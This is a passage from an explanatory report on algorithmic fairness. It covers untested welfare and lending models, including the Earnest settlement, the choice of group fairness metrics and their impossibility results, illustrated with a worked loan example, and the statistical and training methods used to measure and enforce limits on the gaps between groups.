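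Newer methods can compare labels using less data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) compared total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions as candidate labels, using data from 1,024 patients, half of them Black and half white. This was about 3% of the available data, but it was enough for the method to identify which label would introduce the least bias. The researchers supplied all three labels, so the method did not have to generate alternatives.

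### Tests that nobody ran

Some organisations have not tested their models for bias at all, let alone considered whether they are testing against the right label. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives two examples from its journalists' earlier investigations of welfare fraud detection software. The city of Rotterdam said it had never run code to test whether its model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency, CNAF, confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias.

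Those admissions mean that neither body had grounds to call its model fair, though they do not by themselves show that either model was unfair. This matters because a flag can lead to an investigation of someone's finances and home life. Outsiders could not easily check the models' fairness themselves. Lighthouse spent more than a year fighting for the code and data behind some of the systems it investigated.

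In July 2025 the private student-loan company Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations by the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office that its lending models disadvantaged Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). Earnest denied the allegations, and no court has ruled on them. In the settlement document, *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the office alleges that Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact.

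Earnest had a fair-lending policy that required the compliance officer to receive written certification that each new lending criterion complied. According to the Attorney General, the officer never received one. One criterion, used until September 2017, was the average default rate among former students of the applicant's college. The office alleges that this criterion made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to have their scores penalized. The label was also a problem, because Earnest allegedly designed a later model, at least in part, to reproduce the decisions of its earlier lending process, which the office considered arbitrary.

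Under the settlement, Earnest must test its models every year, and again after events such as an update or a credible employee complaint. It must also appoint the chair of an internal oversight team, who is responsible for the testing, and report to the Attorney General for several years. In practice, the old policy had neither a testing schedule nor a person responsible for testing. The settlement does not name a metric or set a limit on the gap between groups, so Earnest still has to decide what counts as a failure.

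### Whose job is it?

Inside a company, a fairness requirement can go unstated because each person involved has a reason to leave it to somebody else. For the master's thesis *Multi-Level Fairness Framework* at Delft University of Technology, Sethia (2021) interviewed nine people at the Dutch bank ING about three machine-learning models. Sethia distinguished between model owners, developers and subject-matter experts, and identified three obstacles. Staff needed prompting to consider fairness at all, they had no procedure for specifying what it meant for their model, and people in different roles lacked a shared vocabulary for discussing it. Sethia built a digital guide to address these obstacles and tested it in four further interviews at the bank.

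Deadlines make this worse. Sethia cites earlier research in industry, which found that engineering teams' plans for delivering and maintaining products compete with the work of correcting bias. Many teams also release a minimal version first and improve it in stages, which gives them a reason to postpone fairness. Some of the delay is unavoidable, since people may recognise a fairness requirement only after seeing the model in use. Nine interviews at one bank in 2021 can show that these obstacles exist, but not how common they are or whether the spread of AI regulation since then has reduced them.

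*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* suggests a similar explanation for the care-management case. The data scientists may not have known how much unequal access to care would distort costs, the compliance staff may not have known enough about fairness metrics to check, and the doctors may not have known that a low score could reflect past undertreatment. This is conjecture, since nobody has published interviews with the people involved. It is plausible, though, because only one profession chose the label, while the missing knowledge was spread across all three.

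Even a team that wants to test for fairness may lack the data. The hospital in the Obermeyer study had recorded race as patients reported it, so its staff could have made the same comparison at any time. Student lenders usually lack this data, because US rules generally stop lenders from asking applicants about race except for mortgages. The settlement with Earnest does not include race among the records the company must keep about each applicant, so its annual tests will probably have to rely on estimates of race. In Europe, privacy law also limits who may see such data. Amsterdam could not give Lighthouse the individual records it needed to check the city's welfare model, so the city had to run the journalists' tests itself.

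Companies also have a legal motive not to test for unfairness. If they measure a gap, a plaintiff or regulator might later obtain the record, so a cautious lawyer may prefer that no record exist. The Massachusetts case weakens that reasoning, because the Attorney General's Office treated the failure to test as part of the alleged offence and claimed that Earnest "knew or should have known" that its practices were unfair.

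### The objection that formulas strip out context

In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) see a danger in measuring more and sooner, which has seemed to be the remedy so far. They argue that fairness is a property of social and legal systems, such as a court or a labour market, and that it is a mistake to attribute it to software alone. Fairlearn's warning about the formalism trap comes from their work, which also describes four other traps.

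One reason is that teams draw the boundary of the system too narrowly. Suppose a developer guarantees that a risk score will keep racial disparities in detention below some limit. Judges are free to ignore the score, and if they depart from it more often for one group than another, the guarantee no longer holds. The same can happen in lending. Until 2018, underwriters at the lender Earnest could in practice override the model's recommendations on both approval and price, so even a perfect test of the model would have missed some of the final decisions.

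They also argue that fairness depends on procedure. Firing someone because of race is illegal, but firing the same person for a legitimate reason is not, although the outcome is identical. A metric that measures only outcomes cannot distinguish the two cases. Societies also argue about what fairness means and revise their definitions, so fixing one in code is, in their words, "to pick sides". Once designers have built in a definition, they may declare the problem solved. A team that starts from the model may also never ask whether anyone should build it.

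A model contains a formula whether or not anybody formalises fairness. The care-management algorithm had no fairness definition, yet its use of cost as the label still favoured some patients over others. Leaving fairness out protects the social context only if the rest of the objective is also open to discussion, which it seldom is. Selbst and colleagues accept that designers will use mathematics, but want them to consider whose problem each definition solves and to include at least one social element, such as the institution that acts on the scores, in the system they analyse.

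Cooper (2020), in *Where Is the Normative Proof*, accepts much of the criticism but draws a different lesson from it. Cooper argues that researchers who prove theorems about fairness state their mathematical assumptions but not their moral ones. One example is a proposal to improve predictions for a disadvantaged group by collecting more data about its members alone. The fairness metric improves, but the proposal rests on an unstated assumption that collecting data is harmless, and it burdens people whom the authorities may already watch more closely than others. Cooper recommends stating such assumptions and then varying them to see whether the conclusion still holds. On this view, writing a requirement down allows other people to object to it.

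The health-care case supports the critics' view that teams should discuss a system's purpose before choosing a metric. A team that chose a metric first could easily have picked equal accuracy in predicting costs, or a minimum selection rate for Black patients, and the algorithm would have passed both. Discussing what the programme was for and which patients it was supposed to help might have prevented the harm, but that discussion had to happen before anyone chose a label.

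## Which group metrics make fairness measurable, and why must one choose?

A bank that has chosen a sensible label, such as whether a borrower repays, must still decide which rates should match across groups. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) lists four group metrics as the most widely used: demographic parity, equalised odds, equal opportunity and predictive parity. The same decisions can satisfy one metric and fail another. Much of this conflict follows from arithmetic, so careful engineering can reduce it but seldom remove it.

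### One set of loans, four metrics

Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 500 from group B apply for loans, and somebody knows which of them would repay.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved (true positives, TP) | 480 | 140 |
| Would repay, refused (false negatives, FN) | 120 | 60 |
| Would default, approved (false positives, FP) | 80 | 30 |
| Would default, refused (true negatives, TN) | 320 | 270 |

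The base rate, the share who would repay, is 60% in A and 40% in B. The bank makes the right decision for 80% of A and 82% of B, so comparing accuracy would raise no concern, but other rates differ more.

| Rate | Formula | A | B | Metric that requires it to be equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) / all applicants | 56% | 34% | Demographic parity |
| True-positive rate | TP / (TP + FN) | 80% | 70% | Equal opportunity, equalised odds |
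| False-positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 20% | 10% | Equalised odds |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 85.7% | 82.4% | Predictive parity |

The selection rates give an impact ratio of 0.34 / 0.56 = 0.61, well below four-fifths. Among people who would repay, the bank refuses 30% of B and 20% of A. Among people who would default, it approves members of A twice as often as members of B. These results suggest that the bank treats B worse. Yet the approved members of B default a little more often than the approved members of A, which a defender of the bank could cite as a sign that it set a lower standard for B.

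When a lender's model predicts repayment, a false positive helps the applicant, at least at first, and a false negative harms them. In criminal justice, the "positive" outcome is usually reoffending, so a false positive can mean jail for someone who would not have reoffended.

### Why the rates cannot all match

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that a simple identity links these rates. Take a group of N people with base rate p. The bank approves TPR × p × N people who would repay and FPR × (1 − p) × N who would default, where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. If PPV stands for precision, then the ratio of bad loans to good ones is (1 − PPV) / PPV. Setting the two expressions for that ratio equal gives

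FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

The factor p/(1 − p) is 1.5 for A and 0.67 for B, and the bank can't change it. If both groups had A's precision of 0.857 and true-positive rate of 0.8, the false-positive rate would have to be 0.20 in A and 0.089 in B.

The bank can choose which rates to equalise, but it cannot equalise all of them. Applying A's true-positive and false-positive rates to B would mean approving 160 people who would repay and 60 who would default, so only 73% of B's approved applicants would repay. Approving 56% of B, to match A's selection rate, would mean making 280 loans in a group where only 200 people would repay. Even a bank that predicted every repayment and default correctly would approve 60% of A and 40% of B, an impact ratio of 0.67.

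The identity explains much of the dispute over the COMPAS reoffending scores. ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to be labelled high-risk. The maker of COMPAS replied, also correctly, that a high-risk label was about equally predictive for both groups. Chouldechova analysed records of 6,150 defendants, in which 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended. With equal precision and equal true-positive rates, those base rates alone would make the false-positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants.

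But part of the difference between 51% and 39% may reflect policing. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) points out that Black and white people who commit the same offence often face different chances of arrest, particularly for minor crimes.

Choosing a different cut-off would not help, because a similar conflict exists in the scores. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, considered three conditions: calibration within groups, equal average scores across groups for people who would repay, and equal average scores for people who would default. Call those two averages y and x. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so p·y + (1 − p)·x = p, which rearranges to

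(1 − p) · x = p · (1 − y)

If two groups have different values of p but the same x and y, the equation can hold for both only when x = 0 and y = 1, which means prediction is perfect. The other exception is when the groups have equal base rates. Giving everyone the same score can then meet all three conditions, though such a score is useless. The theorem also applies to scores that people assign by judgement.

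### How much conflict is left in practice?

Hardly anyone needs exact equality. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that even nearly meeting the three conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. How close prediction must be to perfect, or base rates to equal, depends on the size of the gaps allowed. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, counted the combinations of error rates and precision that two groups could have. Allowing gaps of up to ten percentage points, rather than none, multiplied the number of workable combinations by about 55. With a five-point tolerance, they found many workable combinations whenever the base rates were less than 20 points apart.

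The loan example is right at that edge. If a model approved 480 good and 60 bad borrowers from group A, and 170 good and 30 bad from group B, the groups' true-positive rates, false-positive rates and precision would each differ by at most five percentage points. But that model would classify 82% of A and 88% of B correctly, which would require better predictions than the bank has now. The model's impact ratio would still be only 0.74.

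Bell and colleagues also searched five real datasets for selections of people that met all three conditions without losing precision. They often found them, including for men and women in Taiwanese loan records. But in one Ukrainian school test, no selection worked for the two sexes, although their base rates were only 6.4 points apart, at 4.3% and 10.7%. A gap of that size matters more when both rates are far from 50%. Because the search used the true outcomes, a successful search proves that a fair selection exists but not that a model could find it from an applicant's features.

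Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, replace the yes-or-no impossibility with a budget. They assume that a score is calibrated for the population as a whole. Weighted sums of two kinds of unfairness, miscalibration within groups and unequal scores for people with the same outcome, then add up to

mean squared error × [P(A given repaid) − P(A given defaulted)]

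In the loan example, each applicant's score can be the overall repayment rate for their decision, 0.85 if approved and 0.23 if refused. The mean squared error is then 0.154. Group A makes up 75% of those who would repay and 57% of those who would default, a gap of 0.179 before rounding, so the budget is 0.154 × 0.179 = 0.0275. Unequal scores account for 48% of it and miscalibration for the rest. An adjustment that leaves the error unchanged can only shift unfairness between the two, whereas a more accurate model reduces the total. Because gaps in opposite directions cancel, a small total can hide large gaps. Elzayn and Goldin also show that the impossibility need not hold for outcomes with more than two values, such as an amount of money.

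*The Pokémon Theorem* proves that a model can satisfy any finite checklist of fairness criteria and still violate another one if the two groups' data differ at all, even when their base rates are equal. The result is weaker than it sounds because it counts every statistical difference between the groups as a violation of some criterion, including differences that nobody would call unfair. It is a good reason not to certify a model as simply "fair", but it does not show that every model is unfair.

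### The value judgement in each metric

Someone therefore has to choose a metric, and the choice depends partly on whose point of view seems to matter most. Predictive parity and calibration suit the person who makes the decision. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that if a score of 0.8 meant different things in different groups, a lender would have an incentive to treat people with the same score differently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, the philosopher Brian Hedden holds that calibration within groups is the only statistical measure that fairness requires.

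Equalised odds requires that applicants who would repay have the same chance of a loan in every group, and that applicants who would default do too. The first requirement is one that an applicant who would repay can reasonably ask for. Equal opportunity keeps only that requirement, which makes sense if wrongly refusing someone is the error that matters. Which error matters depends on how the prediction is used. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains, wrongly labelling someone high-risk is very different when the label leads to extra services than when it leads to prison.

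Demographic parity ignores who would repay, which is its main weakness but also a strength when the label is suspect. Raghavan and Kim, in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, give the example of a firm that discriminated in the past and now predicts its own earlier hiring decisions. Error rates measured against those decisions can look equal across groups, but selection rates can still reveal a gap between groups because they do not use the label.

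*On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) argues that every fairness mechanism relies on an assumption about how recorded data relate to the thing people care about but cannot observe, such as creditworthiness. If repayment records measure creditworthiness well, there is a strong case for metrics that use them, but if they mostly reflect who had money to fall back on, the case for comparing selection rates is stronger. Repairing the data first does not remove the need for such an assumption. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites an experiment in which Sariola and colleagues resampled hiring data until the groups had equal base rates. Traditional measures then indicated parity, but the researchers still found a disparity of about 10% when they measured it with data from an audit study.

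Corbett-Davies and Goel make the most serious objection to error rates as a measure of discrimination. The rates depend on how risk is distributed within each group as well as on the bank's standard. Ariel Procaccia's lecture notes for a Harvard course (2026) describe a lender that knows everyone's exact probability of repaying and approves anyone at 75% or above. The probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100% in one group and from 50% to 100% in the other. Although the lender treats equal risks identically, it refuses 56% of the people who would repay in the first group and 42% in the second. Precision has the same weakness, because it averages over everyone above the cut-off. The slightly higher default rate among B's approved borrowers is therefore poor evidence that the bank set a lower bar for them.

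Corbett-Davies and Goel would rather the lender estimated each person's risk as accurately as possible, using protected characteristics if they help, and applied one threshold to everyone. They accept that calibration alone cannot guarantee that a lender has done this honestly. A lender could score people only by neighbourhood and deny loans to creditworthy people in poorer areas, and its scores could still be calibrated.

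Given that concession, error rates can still be relevant. The Stanford entry describes an argument by the philosopher David Grant that disadvantaged people tend to have fewer of the features that predict good outcomes, so those who would repay a loan struggle to prove it. A lower true-positive rate may then reflect the lender's choice of what data to collect. Unequal error rates are best treated as a reason to look for a cause, which the rates alone cannot identify. Data cannot resolve the deeper moral disagreement over whether fairness means the same standard for people with the same estimated risk or the same chance for people with the same eventual outcome.

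Some researchers prefer individual fairness, which avoids groups and requires that similar individuals receive similar decisions. Benítez-Peña and colleagues note that it is rarer in practice because someone must first define "similar". It can also conflict with group metrics. If a bank sets a separate threshold for each group to equalise approval rates, two nearly identical applicants from different groups can get different decisions.

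### Differences and ratios

Even after choosing a metric, the bank can express a gap as a difference or as a ratio. In the loan example the true-positive rates are ten points apart and so are the false-positive rates, but the ratio of the lower rate to the higher is 0.875 for the former and 0.5 for the latter. Yeh, Metevier and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics*, give the general relation:

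1 − ratio = difference / larger rate

When both rates are low, a small difference between groups can correspond to a large ratio. If a tool wrongly labels 2% of Black defendants and 1% of white defendants as high-risk, the difference is only one percentage point, but Black defendants are twice as likely to be wrongly labelled. Yeh and colleagues recommend ratios by default, because a ratio close to 1 guarantees a small difference, but not the reverse. Researchers conventionally use differences, as *No-Free-Fairness* (2026) also notes. When Yeh and colleagues asked five teams of researchers why they had used differences, all five said that earlier papers had done so.

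The default is less convincing when the rates are high. Raghavan and Kim compare an employer that hires 2% of white and 1.5% of Black applicants with one that hires 90% and 73%. The first employer's ratio is 0.75, which is below four-fifths. The second's is 0.81, which is above it, although its 17-point gap affects far more people. The ratio also changes if someone counts rejections instead of hires. The second employer rejects 10% of white and 27% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.37, but the difference is still 17 points. Publishing the two underlying rates avoids the problem, since a reader can calculate both the ratio and the difference from them.

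### Gaps that could be luck

To check whether luck could explain a gap between two selection rates, auditors usually run a z-test, which divides the gap by the typical size of a chance gap:

z = (s_A − s_B) / √( s(1 − s)(1/n_A + 1/n_B) )

Here s_A and s_B are the groups' rates, s is the combined rate, and n_A and n_B are the numbers of people in each group. If the true rates were equal, z would fall outside −1.96 to 1.96 only about 5% of the time. For the bank's approvals z is 8.0, so chance is not a plausible explanation. For precision z is only 1.07, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 28% of the time, so the one comparison that seemed to favour B may be noise.

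A confidence interval is more informative because it gives the range of values that fit the data. The 95% interval for the bank's impact ratio runs from 0.53 to 0.69, entirely below 0.8. With a tenth as many applicants and the same approval rates, the interval would run from 0.40 to 0.93. The bank could still be fairly sure that a gap existed, but not that the ratio was below 0.8.

With very few people, auditors use Fisher's exact test, which calculates the probability directly from all the ways the approvals could have been split between the groups. Raghavan and Kim describe a firm that hires three of ten men and two of ten women, where hiring one more woman and one fewer man would reverse the gap. With huge samples, almost any gap, however trivial, is statistically significant. Raghavan and Kim warn that rules based on significance may tempt firms to test on small datasets, where a real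 disparity is unlikely to reach significance, so a non-significant result from 20 people is not evidence of fairness.

Running many tests makes false alarms more likely. An auditor who runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" gap even if none exists. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. The bank's gap in true-positive rates has a p-value of 0.003, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about three times in a thousand. That is below the corrected threshold for four tests (0.0125) but above the threshold for 20 (0.0025). The correction makes false accusations against the bank less likely, but it also makes real disparities harder to detect, especially in small groups. An auditor looking for problems to investigate, rather than proof of wrongdoing, can reasonably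 use a looser standard.

### Groups within groups

In the earlier mortgage example, approval rates matched by sex and by race but not for the two combined, a problem researchers call fairness gerrymandering. *The Pokémon Theorem* credits Kearns and colleagues (2018) with showing that an audit of a few subgroups can miss unfairness to others. Pooling several jobs or branches into one figure can similarly hide a gap.

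Checking every combination of characteristics quickly leaves too few people in each group for precise estimates. Two sexes, five racial groups, four age bands and a yes-or-no record of disability make 80 combinations, so 1,500 applicants would average about 19 per combination. An approval rate of 50% among 19 people has a margin of error of roughly 22 percentage points. Combining characteristics can also worsen the conflict between metrics. Bell and colleagues prove that the largest gap in base rates between combined groups is at least as large as the gap between the broader groups that contain them.

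Multicalibration covers many overlapping groups without a separate model or report for each. The developer defines a family of groups by simple rules, such as every combination of up to three recorded characteristics. For every score v, and every group in the family that is large enough to measure, the share of group members with that score who repay must be within a small tolerance of v. An algorithm searches for a group and score where this fails, shifts those people's scores towards their actual repayment rate, and searches again. Every shift lowers the mean squared error by at least a fixed amount, so the process must end.

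Multicalibration still requires someone to choose the family of groups. According to the Stanford entry, the philosopher Lily Hu argues that no imperfect score can be calibrated for every possible group, so it is wrong to claim that a score means the same thing whatever group a person belongs to. For example, "everyone who will default" is a group, and a score is calibrated for it only if it gives every member a 100% risk of default. Like ordinary calibration, multicalibration does not equalise approval or error rates.

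### When nobody recorded the group

All these calculations assume that the bank knows who belongs to A and who to B. American lenders and agencies that have no record of race often estimate it from names and addresses. The standard method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It starts with the racial make-up of people who share the applicant's surname, then adjusts for where the applicant lives:

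P(group given surname and area) ∝ P(group given surname) × P(area given group)

If 60% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 40% are white, and a Black person is four times as likely as a white person to live in the applicant's area, the odds that the applicant is Black are 0.6 × 4 to 0.4 × 1, or a probability of 86%. This calculation assumes that surname and address are independent within each racial group.

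A good probability for each person can still give a bad estimate of the disparity. Suppose the bank from the loan example has only the district to go on, and the approvals look like this:

| | East | West |
|---|---|---|
| Group A approved | 480 of 800 | 80 of 200 |
| Group B approved | 50 of 100 | 120 of 400 |

The true gap in approval rates is 22 points, as before. The bank knows from other data that 89% of applicants in the East and 33% in the West belong to A, and that it approved 59% of applicants in the East and 33% in the West. Counting each applicant as partly A and partly B, in proportion to their district's shares, gives an estimated gap of 15.3 points. This is too low because it leaves out the differences between A and B within each district. Fitting a straight line of approval against the probability of belonging to A gives 46 points. This is too high because it attributes an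 advantage shared by both groups in the East to membership in A.

Elzayn, Black and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features*, work out the error of each estimate exactly. With D for the true gap, f for the decision, B for actual membership of the group and b for its estimated probability, the weighted and straight-line estimates approach

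D_weighted = D − E[Cov(f, B given b)] / Var(B)

D_line = D + E[Cov(f, b given B)] / Var(b)

as the sample grows. Cov, the covariance, is positive when two quantities tend to rise together, and Var is the variance. If both covariances are positive, the true gap must lie between the two estimates, as it does here. If both are negative, the estimates swap roles. If their signs differ, the true gap can lie outside the range altogether.

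The bank cannot check those signs without knowing some people's actual group, so Elzayn and colleagues need a small set of applicants with recorded race, alongside the estimates for everyone else. Such sets exist. Researchers studying audits by the US tax authority (IRS) matched some taxpayers to voter registration files that record race, and Meta began asking users about their race through an outside polling company after a settlement over housing advertisements. In tests on voter data and COMPAS records, the method produced ranges up to 5.5 times narrower than those from earlier methods.

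The range can still be too wide to show whether a bank has met its own requirement. An estimate of 15 to 46 points proves a breach if the bank's limit is 10 points, but not if the limit is 30. To resolve the second case, the bank would need better information about who its applicants are.

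## How is a fairness requirement enforced on a model?

Once a bank can measure the gap between groups, it can make training respect a limit on that gap. The standard way to write this is

minimise L(f) subject to D(f) ≤ ε

where L(f) is the model's average loss, D(f) is the disparity between groups, and ε is the largest disparity the bank will tolerate. Mathematicians call this constrained optimisation.

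In the loan example, the bank approves 560 of 1,000 applicants from group A and 170 of 500 from group B, an impact ratio of 0.61. If the bank wants a ratio of at least 0.8, it can define D as 0.8 times A's approval rate minus B's approval rate, and set ε to zero. The current model has a D of 0.8 × 0.56 − 0.34 = 0.108, which is above zero, so the limit rules it out.

Most methods need limits that are linear in the approval rates, so it helps to rewrite the ratio as a weighted difference. *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* (Cotter, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) calls these limits rate constraints and shows that demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds all fit the form. A limit on approval rates needs no labels, so training can also apply it to people the bank refused.

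The bank can meet its limit by approving 54 more people from B or by cutting A's approvals from 560 to 425. Training produces whichever mixture of the two has the lowest loss. If the bank doesn't want to approve fewer people from A, it has to add another constraint, such as Cotter and colleagues' "no lost benefits", which requires the new model to approve each group at least as often as the old model did.

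### Limits and penalties

Engineers often do something simpler. They add the disparity to the training objective with a fixed weight c, and minimise

L(f) + c · D(f)

Standard training software can handle this without modification, but the formula doesn't set a maximum disparity. The weight only sets how much extra loss is acceptable for a given reduction in disparity, so the bank doesn't know the resulting gap until after training.

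Sometimes no weight produces the model the bank wants. Suppose there are three possible models:

| | Error rate | Gap in approval rates |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 10% | 20 points |
| Model 2 | 12% | 10 points |
| Model 3 | 13% | 0 points |

With a limit of 10 points, the bank gets Model 2, the most accurate of those that comply. With a penalty, it gets Model 1 if c is below 0.15 and Model 3 if c is above it, but never Model 2. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) proves that even in a smooth problem with infinitely many solutions, there can be no penalty weight that gives the same solution as the limit. Such a weight always exists when the problem is convex, which loosely means that each further reduction in disparity lowers accuracy by at least as much as the last. Training a neural network is rarely a convex problem, and even in a convex one the bank would not know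 the right weight in advance.

A team that enforces fairness through a penalty has to guess the penalty's weight, and each guess takes a full training run. Ramirez and colleagues needed seven runs to get within one percentage point of the target when shrinking a neural network to half its size. In *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning*, Troxell, Roemer and Montúfar (2026) wanted a model's average error in predicting employees' pay to be close to zero in each of ten overlapping groups. A penalty weight of 1 achieved this for one group, a weight of 10 for nine, and a weight of 100 for all ten.

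Ramirez and colleagues also argue that a limit makes a bank more accountable than a penalty weight does, which is the most relevant argument for an auditor. Raising ε from 0.05 to 0.10 visibly relaxes the bank's requirement, but lowering c may relax it just as much while looking like routine tuning. An outsider can check whether a model's gap is below 0.05, whereas a weight of 10 doesn't specify a result to check. Cotter and colleagues add that a limit keeps its meaning when the bank adds more limits, while penalty weights can interact in unexpected ways.

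The argument is weaker when a bank's release test already contains a firm limit. The bank can then train with a penalty and reject any model that fails the test. This wastes training runs, but the requirement stays explicit. Ramirez and colleagues accept that penalties suit soft preferences and that constrained problems can be hard to solve.

### Reweighting the data

The least intrusive method changes only how much each training record counts. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues tested a version by Kamiran and Calders in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018). It removes the statistical link between group and outcome by weighting each record. The weight is the number of records with the same group and outcome that would be expected if the two were unrelated, divided by the actual number.

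Of the 1,500 applicants in the loan example, 800 would repay. If repayment did not depend on group, 533 of those 800 would be in A and 267 in B, but the actual numbers are 600 and 200.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of a person who would repay | 0.89 | 1.33 |
| Weight of a person who would default | 1.17 | 0.78 |

In the weighted data, both groups have a 53% repayment rate, so group membership on its own no longer predicts repayment. The bank then trains the model as usual.

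Reweighting does not set a limit, ε, on the disparity between groups. Among people with the same outcome, income and debts may still differ between the groups, and a model that uses them will then approve the groups at different rates. On test data, Agarwal and colleagues found that reweighted models were about as accurate as any with the same disparity, but the disparity was often still substantial.

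### A price that adjusts itself

The Lagrangian method starts from something that looks like a penalty,

L(f) + λ · (D(f) − ε)

but the weight λ changes during training. It acts as a price on disparity and typically starts at zero. After each training step, the computer measures the disparity and updates the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η · (D(f) − ε))

where η is a step size. In the loan example D is 0.108 and ε is zero, so with η = 0.5 the price rises to 0.054. If the next step reduces D to 0.09, the price rises again, to 0.099. It continues to rise until the impact ratio reaches 0.8, and falls if the model overshoots.

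A fixed penalty is the special case in which the step size η is zero. Engineers still have to choose η, but it affects how training reaches the limit, not the limit itself. Ramirez and colleagues trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. The Lagrangian method hit that target with step sizes that differed by orders of magnitude, while no penalty weight from the same grid of values did.

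Approval rates are hard to use in a training objective. Training adjusts the model in small steps, and each step's direction comes from the objective's slope, which is how much the objective changes when the model changes slightly. Suppose the threshold is 0.80 and an applicant scores 0.790. A small change to the model that raises the score to 0.791 changes no decision, so the approval rate stays the same. The rate jumps when the score crosses 0.80, and it is not differentiable there. Everywhere else its slope is zero, which gives no direction for the next step.

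The common remedy is to replace the approval rate with a surrogate, a smooth quantity such as the group's average score. But a model can satisfy the surrogate and still violate the real limit. If half of group A scores 0.95 and half scores 0.55, while everyone in group B scores 0.75, both groups average 0.75, yet the bank approves half of A and nobody in B. Cotter and colleagues warn that a surrogate may also constrain the model more than the real limit requires.

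Their solution, the proxy-Lagrangian, uses the surrogate only in the step that updates the model, because that step needs a slope. The step that updates the weight on the fairness requirement uses the actual count of approvals. In the example just given, that weight would keep rising even though the average scores were already equal, pushing B's scores up until enough of them crossed the threshold.

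With neural networks, the process may also never settle, and can swing between a model that breaks the limit and one that is much stricter than the limit requires. Cotter and colleagues therefore prove their guarantees for a random mixture, which uses one of several models, drawn at random, for each applicant. With m constraints, the mixture needs at most m + 1 models.

Such a mixture can be more accurate than any single model that complies. Tossing a coin to choose between Model 1 and Model 3 in the table above gives an error rate of 11.5% and an average gap of 10 points (if the same coin is used for both groups), which is better than Model 2. The drawback is that when the two models disagree about an applicant, chance determines whether that person gets a loan. Cotter and colleagues also describe a version that produces one fixed model, but it has no guarantee.

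### The reductions method

Agarwal and colleagues turn the same idea into a game that works with any learning algorithm that can give different records different weights. One player, the learner, chooses a model, and the other sets a penalty for violating each constraint. In every round, the second player raises the penalties for violated constraints, and the learner trains a new model from scratch to minimise error plus penalties. The game stops when neither player could gain more than a small amount by changing strategy. The final classifier is a random mixture of the models from all the rounds.

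The learner feels the prices as a change in the cost of approving someone. Under demographic parity, a member of group a costs an extra

δ_a = λ_a / p_a − Σ λ

to approve, where p_a is the group's share of the data, λ_a is the net price attached to the group, and the sum runs over all groups. A negative λ_a means that the model approves the group too rarely. Suppose λ_B is −0.1 and λ_A is zero. B makes up a third of the applicants, so approving a member of B costs 0.2 less than before, and approving a member of A costs 0.1 more.

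If an applicant repays with probability p, approval now has an expected cost of (1 − p) + δ and refusal has an expected cost of p. A learner with access to p and the applicant's group therefore approves when p is above (1 + δ)/2. The game has in effect replaced the single threshold of 0.50 with thresholds of 0.40 for B and 0.55 for A.

The method does not need to know an applicant's group at decision time, which helps lenders who cannot ask about race. Without that information, the model can favour group B only to the extent that other features reveal who belongs to it. The bank still needs group data for training.

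Users can easily misread the limit ε because it applies to the difference between each group's approval rate and the overall rate, so the rates of two groups can differ by more than ε. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of information sheets on bias-reduction software, states that in one widely available implementation the gap between two groups can be up to twice the number the user enters. A user who enters 0.05 may therefore get a gap of 10 percentage points.

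The original method requires linear constraints, so it can't handle some metrics, such as predictive parity. Predictive parity is measured among the people the model approves, and that set changes with the model, which makes the constraint nonlinear. The method also handles only yes-or-no outcomes, but *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) extends it to outcomes with more than two classes. A bank that dislikes randomised decisions can instead try a grid of penalty weights and keep the best single model. This is practical for two groups, but with four groups, equalised odds would require a search in six dimensions.

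### A threshold for each group

The bank can also leave the trained model alone and change only the threshold. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, showed how to do this as accurately as the scores allow. Their method needs only the score, group and outcome of each person in a sample.

To reach an impact ratio of 0.8, the bank must approve at least 0.8 × 56% = 44.8% of B, or 224 people. It now approves 170, so it lowers B's threshold until another 54 qualify. Suppose half of these 54 would repay.

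| | Group A | Group B before | Group B after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 560 | 170 | 224 |
| Of these, would repay | 480 | 140 | 167 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 82% | 82% |
| Precision | 85.7% | 82.4% | 74.6% |
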